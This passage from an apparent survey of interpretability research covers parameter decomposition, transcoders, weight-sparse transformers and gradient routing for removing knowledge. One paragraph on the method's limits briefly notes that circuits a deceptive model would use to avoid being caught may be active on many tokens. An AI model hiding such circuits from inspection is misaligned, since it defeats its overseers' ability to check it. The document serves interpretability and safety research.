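| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training at which the original model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder matrix | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

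The sum of the subcomponents is therefore nearly right, but the selection for each token omits something. When the model runs only the subcomponents with any importance, its loss rises by 0.23, to a level the original model reached after 12% of its training. Late training reduces the loss only slightly, so this percentage makes the error look larger than the rise in loss does, but these late improvements presumably include many of the rarer skills that make circuits hard to separate.

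### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and used each method to replace all four MLP blocks. Their own method raised the loss less for a given number of active parts, whether counted per matrix or per MLP block, and for a given total number of active parameters.

The comparison partly reflected different training goals, since transcoders normally learn to reproduce activations at each layer, whereas the subcomponents learn to preserve the final output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the subcomponents' advantage disappeared. The best transcoders raised the loss by less than 0.2 under the conditions they were trained in, compared with about 0.4 for the subcomponents.

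These transcoders depended on one another's errors. Some were trained on clean inputs from the original model, and others on inputs that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Giving the clean-input transcoders inputs with errors raised the loss by about 3, and the opposite switch also seriously harmed performance. The subcomponents raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 either way. A transcoder can lower the loss by learning to correct other transcoders' errors, which has nothing to do with how the original MLP block works.

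Transcoders are also prone to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. This may be why Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder had no single feature for predicting "during". When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

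They also looked for features in a small transcoder that had more than one close match in a larger one. This was true of 57% of features in one kind of transcoder, but only 2.7% of subcomponents. Subcomponents from separate runs often have no close match at all, which helps keep that figure low, so the steady count is better evidence that the method doesn't keep dividing mechanisms just because it has room to.

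### Previous-token attention across several heads

The docstring model had one attention head with several roles. In the Pile model, one role is spread over several heads.

The query and key matrices of all the heads in a layer read from the same residual stream, so one subcomponent can supply queries or keys to several heads. Apart from a scaling factor, the score that head $h$ gives position $t'$ when it attends from position $t$ is

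$$s^h_{t,t'} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c \cdot x_t)\;\big(U_c^h \cdot R\,U_{c'}^h\big)\;(V_{c'} \cdot x_{t'})$$

Here $x_t$ is the stream at position $t$, $c$ runs over the query subcomponents, and $c'$ runs over the key subcomponents. $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. Only the middle factor differs between heads, so a pair of subcomponents can produce the same attention behaviour in several heads, with a strength and range that vary by head.

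Head 1 of layer 1 (counting both from 0) puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and by the usual standards it is the layer's previous token head. But other heads in the layer attend to recent tokens too. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this attention to query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, both of which matter on more than 96% of tokens. The pair interacts strongly over short distances in several heads. Removing subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect.

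Head 1 also takes part in another behaviour. Key subcomponent 119 responds to punctuation, brackets, new lines and some common connecting words. Together with query subcomponent 316, it directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, which could help the model close brackets or continue a list. Almost every head in the layer contributes, over different distances.

A researcher searching by whole heads would probably label head 1 the previous token head and miss the other heads' contributions. Ablating head 1 would also remove part of the boundary behaviour. The two behaviours would look entangled, even though each has its own key subcomponent, because the head is the wrong unit for separating them.

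The other heads may fetch different information from the same recent tokens, rather than act as backups. Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence for this when they compared the directions that the heads read from and write to, because most pairs overlapped about as much as random matrices would. A single head has only 128 dimensions for carrying information from a 768-dimensional stream, so it may take several heads to carry enough of it.

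A rarer behaviour shows that a subcomponent can activate strongly where it matters little. Query subcomponent 308 activates strongly on verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems", but it usually matters only when a word like "it" or "there" comes earlier, because matching key subcomponents then respond, mainly in heads 3 and 5. The detector is crude and can attend to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. Someone who looked only at activations would conclude that subcomponent 308 detects a class of verbs and would miss the construction it helps to recognise.

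### Six parts or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". To find the circuit, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and looked for the smallest set that preserved this prediction. If they simply switched off everything else, six subcomponents were enough, and they formed two paths:

1. Two subcomponents in the MLP block of layer 0 respond to "princess". Two more, in the value and output matrices of layer 3's attention, carry the information that the noun is female forward to "lost".
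2. Two subcomponents in the MLP block of layer 2 respond to "lost" as a verb and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

The six subcomponents explain only part of how the model predicts "her". Run alone, they raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. The probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could partly restore the other subcomponents, because the six can't suppress the rest of the model's computations that favour other words. Repeating the search against an adversary gave a circuit of 150 subcomponents.

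The indirect object circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 also worked alone, but the princess example shows that this can reveal little about the intact model. The larger circuit is also incomplete, since adversarial ablations still lowered the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues did not work out what most of its 150 subcomponents do.

The same search on "The prince lost", which the model continues with "his", found a circuit of 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess circuit, 95 also appeared in this one at the same positions. Both circuits contained the path for "lost". The prince circuit lacked the path that carries female gender, and the subcomponents in its place were less specific to one gender. Running the princess sentence with only the six-part circuit for "prince" produced "his", which suggests that the model defaults to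 male pronouns unless there is evidence to the contrary.

A search by whole heads could find that attention from "lost" to "princess" matters. But the query and key subcomponents that produce this attention are active on almost every token and direct attention to the previous word. The information about gender is in the value and output subcomponents. Treating the head as one unit would combine a way of directing attention that many behaviours share with information that few of them use.

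The same kind of reuse appears when the model closes an angled bracket in "< u , v >". Layer 1 carries information about the opening bracket forward using query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponents 329 and 119, which also produce the previous-token and boundary behaviours. They have the same function in this circuit as elsewhere, so compression isn't needed to explain their reuse.

Not every subcomponent responds to a single kind of text, though. One in the path for "princess" responds to female names and text about women, but also to various other contexts, including scientific ones. It could combine several circuits that the method failed to split, or have a general function that nobody has recognised.

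### Changing every emoticon to a surprised face

If a subcomponent captures one mechanism, changing it should alter one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in an MLP matrix of layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but little or not at all to colons elsewhere. They edited one by hand, replacing its write vector with the direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A rule for replacing tokens couldn't do this, because it would also affect ordinary colons.

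For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a weight matrix, to make the same change while leaving other predictions alone. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and on general text. An adapter trained on 10 examples did less damage near emoticons than the hand edit did, but more damage in general text. An adapter trained on 947 examples did less damage than the hand edit on both measures.

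The edit needed no further training, and its effect was predictable from what the subcomponent appeared to do. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it. They also measured success only on tokens where the edited subcomponent was active, so the result doesn't show how many emoticons the edit missed.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* later tried to destroy the same model's ability to predict German. Rescaling 16 subcomponents worked but often also ruined French, Spanish and Italian. According to their automated labels, most of the 16 responded to foreign languages in general. Rescaling only the one labelled as German left French and Spanish almost untouched, and the new scale could be learned from as few as four German tokens. LoRA adapters needed 32 tokens to do the same with equally little damage to English.

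Performance on Italian still suffered, and closer inspection showed that the subcomponent wasn't purely German. Like the emoticon edit, this result is clearer evidence that the subcomponent can control the model's German than that the ability is stored there. The best solution reversed the subcomponent's sign, which pushes predictions away from German, and removing the subcomponent might do much less. The comparison also favours the subcomponent, because the original decomposition had already used a great deal of German text to find it.

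### Cost and remaining error

Decomposing a model can require a network larger than the model itself. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. Training the decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model, and each step included several rounds of adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to make the method more efficient, but they haven't yet shown that it works on a model with billions of parameters.

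The decomposition also fails when an adversary searches longer for harmful ablations. The model's predictions diverged from the original by 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and by 25 nats after 160. The latter is far worse than guessing uniformly among all the tokens, which would give at most 10.8 nats. Shi and colleagues conclude that the trained decomposition only partly meets the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. They add that nobody has tested whether the method separates real connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

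The method is also limited by its assumption that each mechanism is used on only some inputs. A commenter on *interpreting language model parameters*, a forum post announcing the work, suggested that the most important circuits, such as those a deceptive model would use to avoid being caught, may be active on many tokens. One of the researchers replied that the method can find a mechanism in constant use, as it did with previous-token attention. But it would have trouble telling apart many circuits in the same layer that were all active on every token. The frequency penalty does not favour separating two circuits that are always needed together.

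### Whether there is one true decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with different random seeds to test whether it keeps finding the same mechanisms. They matched each vector with the most similar one from another run and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means identical directions. The average was 0.48 for write vectors and 0.52 for read vectors, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was only 0.28. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised this only to 0.32, so the runs seem to differ in more than how they divide the same larger mechanisms, though the researchers hadn't tuned the grouping carefully.

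Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations were more consistent (0.61 to 0.81) than those trained on the final output (0.35 to 0.44). Consistency therefore depends partly on the training goal, and a method can be consistent without being faithful to the original computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition has to exist. Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour, and there may likewise be many equally faithful ways to divide one setting into parts. A strong adversary can break the main decomposition, so the runs may also disagree simply because they are imperfect approximations of the same answer. If so, they should become more alike as the method improves.

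## Training a language model with very few connections

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to separate circuits after training has mixed them. Another approach is to change training so that circuits are less likely to overlap. The group lasso did this for one composite parity task, but only by destroying the model's ability to do the other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited how many connections a model could have while trying to keep all of its skills.

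### One weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code generated by larger models and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, they zero all but the largest entries of every weight matrix, keeping the same fraction in each. The model starts dense, and the fraction kept usually shrinks over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can come back if a later step makes it large enough to keep. They also zero activations, but less strictly, leaving about a quarter of them nonzero.

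Under this limit, sharing neurons is a disadvantage because it uses more weights. In the hand-built network, each circuit neuron has six copies, so one weight of a small circuit becomes 36 weights in the large network. A circuit with its own neurons would need only one. Giving every circuit its own neurons takes a wider model, but extra width doesn't count toward the limit, which covers only nonzero weights. When Gao and colleagues widened a model without adding nonzero weights, its loss fell and its circuits shrank.

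The researchers measured circuits on 20 hand-written tasks, in each of which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one task, it must close a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it must continue with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether a variable defined earlier holds a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning method searches for the smallest set of nodes that performs it. A node is a neuron or a channel, meaning a single number that an attention head computes or that a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The method gives each node a switch:

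$$x_i \;\mapsto\; H(\tau_i)\,x_i + \bigl(1 - H(\tau_i)\bigr)\,\bar{x}_i$$

$H$ is 1 if $\tau_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over the training text. The method adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node it keeps. The step function $H$ has no useful gradient, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target loss is usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

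Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. They were also necessary, since ablating a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task. Gao and colleagues tested each circuit only on its own task, so they didn't measure whether ablating it also affected other tasks.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

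1. Two neurons in the first MLP block read the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The sign of that signal determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The circuit's four main components are the two neurons, the channel the head uses for matching queries to keys, and the channel it uses for copying. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 could let the same components take part in other behaviours, so deleting the components could still damage those behaviours. Some of these 32 edges may do nothing important, though, so their number only sets an upper limit on the overlap. Gao and colleagues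 found that some of the circuit's nodes, but not all, had a single meaning across the training text.

The same four components in a dense model with a residual stream of 2,048 channels would have about 16,000 edges. A researcher could examine 32 edges one by one to find out what else the components do.

### Counting brackets

Another task is to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets from their embeddings. A head in layer 2 then attends about equally to every token, so it averages the bracket signal over the text so far. A head in layer 4 predicts two closing brackets if this average is above a threshold.

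An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the signal is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one.

Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction in the full, unpruned model, which closed long nested lists with too few brackets. They could also make it close a flat list with too many by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they also rely on something like an average. (In the dense model from the previous section, closing an angled bracket relied on attention that other behaviours also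 used.)

This circuit is less isolated than the one for strings. A simplified diagram has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges, partly because some of them seemed redundant. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models.

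### Circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. But the pruning method could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori used it to look for a circuit that follows a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", where the model normally predicts "he" or "she". About 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

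Pruning also found circuits that used the wrong rule for a real task. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name worked just as well. The full model was also right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. But many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that gave the right pronoun almost no probability on those same-gender sentences.

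Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. With averages, even the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had about 100 nodes. Drori concluded that the pruning method is flawed, but this doesn't settle whether sparse training is promising. In a reply, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition recommended using the random or adversarial ablations from that method, which guard against removing nodes whose effects cancel out.

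This objection is weaker for the bracket circuit, which predicted new mistakes in the unpruned model, than for the factor of 16, which depends on the pruning method for every task.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Instead of searching for circuits, researchers can study what each remaining weight does across all the text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight to zero at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python rules for when each weight matters, such as "the token is `import` or `from`".

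To test a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule held, then everywhere except where it did not. Let $L_0$ be the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$ the losses in the two tests. The score is

$$\min\left(1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0},\;\; \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}\right)$$

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule holds leaves an increase of 0.0001, the first term is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.00085, the second term is 0.85, and the score is also 0.85. A rule passed only if it scored at least 0.75 and held on no more than half of the tokens.

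| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the nonzero weights sampled. The two models from Drori make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. In that pair, sparse training made reliable explanations about six times as common. The exact percentages are less certain because changing the language model that wrote the rules could move them by up to 30 points. The order of the four models stayed the same despite this change.

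Even in the sparsest model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. Some may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, because the rules dealt only with nearby tokens. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Still, individual weights can reveal distinctions that can't be seen by looking at whole neurons. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers in general, but it has separate input weights for numbers with one, two and three digits.

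### The cost, and ways to use existing models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Current chips are built to multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post from the same project, calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" but justifies it by describing weight sparsity as a straightforward way to ensure that a model has no useless interference weights.

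The models also become harder to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one.

The researchers trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" before every attention and MLP block that translate activations in both directions between the models. Training rewards accurate translation and matching the dense model's predictions when one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest. This makes it possible to change one understandable node in the sparse model and translate that change into the dense model.

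When researchers changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second test, changing a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests show that translated changes can control a dense model, but not that the dense model uses the same circuits as the sparse one.

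Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an existing model and approximate each of its weight matrices as a product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few. Each unit is a rank-one piece of the matrix, like the subcomponents of parameter decomposition. But this method limits the number of connections per unit, rather than the number of units needed to process each token, as parameter decomposition does.

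When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the model's loss was 3.90. Adjusting the remaining nonzero weights brought it down to 3.44. A model they trained to be sparse from the start, with the same 26.8 million nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but used 2.88 billion tokens, compared with 20.6 million for the decomposition. But the decomposition inherits what GPT-2 learned in its original training, so its token count covers only the analysis of an existing model and excludes the training needed to produce one.

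Yan and colleagues found circuits for four tasks in both the decomposed model and the model trained to be sparse. Removing the decomposed model's circuits impaired all four tasks. In the model trained to be sparse, removing the circuits for indirect objects and docstrings had almost no effect or improved performance. However, both models kept about a third of their weights, so neither was nearly as sparse as the models that kept 1 weight in 1,000. The method also worked on Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, but there it replaced only one matrix.

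Part of the benefit comes from sparsity itself, since exact factorisations of one GPT-2 matrix into dense parts needed more connections for the same tasks. A less drastic option is to make only the attention sparse in a trained model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that this preserved the original loss and made circuits orders of magnitude smaller. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many MLP neurons can be active at once, instead of how many weights exist, and finds that moderately widening the model can offset the loss from extreme sparsity.

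### Sending gradients to chosen parts of the network

Limiting a model's connections doesn't determine which part of the model learns which skills, and smaller circuits aren't necessarily more specialised. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Golechha and colleagues, who trained networks to form clusters that barely interact. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialised in particular tasks.

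Gradient routing uses labels on the training data to control where the network stores particular knowledge. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let the whole network process each example as usual but block some of the gradients that would update it. If gradients from virology text reach only certain neurons, only those neurons learn from it. Deleting those neurons after training should remove the knowledge.

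In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and, in the middle layers, sent the gradients for the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. That dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't labelled. They call this absorption. Once a region has learned something useful for related text, the model uses it there too and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but it also means that the labels don't exactly determine what a region learns.

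The separation was poor in a larger model, which had 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, including "virus", "DNA" and "cell", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP blocks. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text. The researchers then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, and on two biology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. After this training, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology text and 0.03 higher on web text. The deletion had therefore removed something specific to biology, but the model had also used those neurons for general text.

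Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter. Text labelled for removal can update only the reserved weights, and some of the other text passes through the model with those weights switched off, so that the rest learns to work without them. To measure how much knowledge leaked into the other weights, they trained a model on English and Spanish stories and then removed the Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the remaining weights learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. Filtering out the labelled text would let the model learn from all 144 million. Leakage decreased as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

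They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, having reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for the subject. The model needed 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had unlearned biology only after training relearned it in 50 steps. The method reduced general performance by about as much as a 5% cut in training compute would.

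Roland and colleagues instead give each MLP block a small extra module for each restricted subject. The main block always runs, and a developer can switch the modules on or off to serve different users. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, the model performed about as well as five separate models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute. The modules added at most 10% to the active MLP parameters. LoRA adapters trained on each subject did about as well, but unlike the modules, they generally interfered with one another when several were on at once.

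When half of the data had no labels, switching off the modules reduced performance on the removed subjects to the level an ordinary model reached after 60% of its training. With data filtering, performance matched that of an ordinary model after 85% of its training. Even at the 60% level, a model can still predict text on those subjects fairly well, partly because general language skills help with any subject. Removal became more effective as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

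These methods separate a few subjects chosen in advance, but the circuits for everything else can still overlap. They also can't separate wanted from unwanted skills where both need the same step. If the main network learns a piece of cell biology that virology also uses, the model will keep that knowledge when the virology module is off. If only the module learns it, turning the module off will also make the model worse at ordinary biology. Roland and colleagues accept that when two capabilities overlap this much, a clean separation may be impossible by any method.
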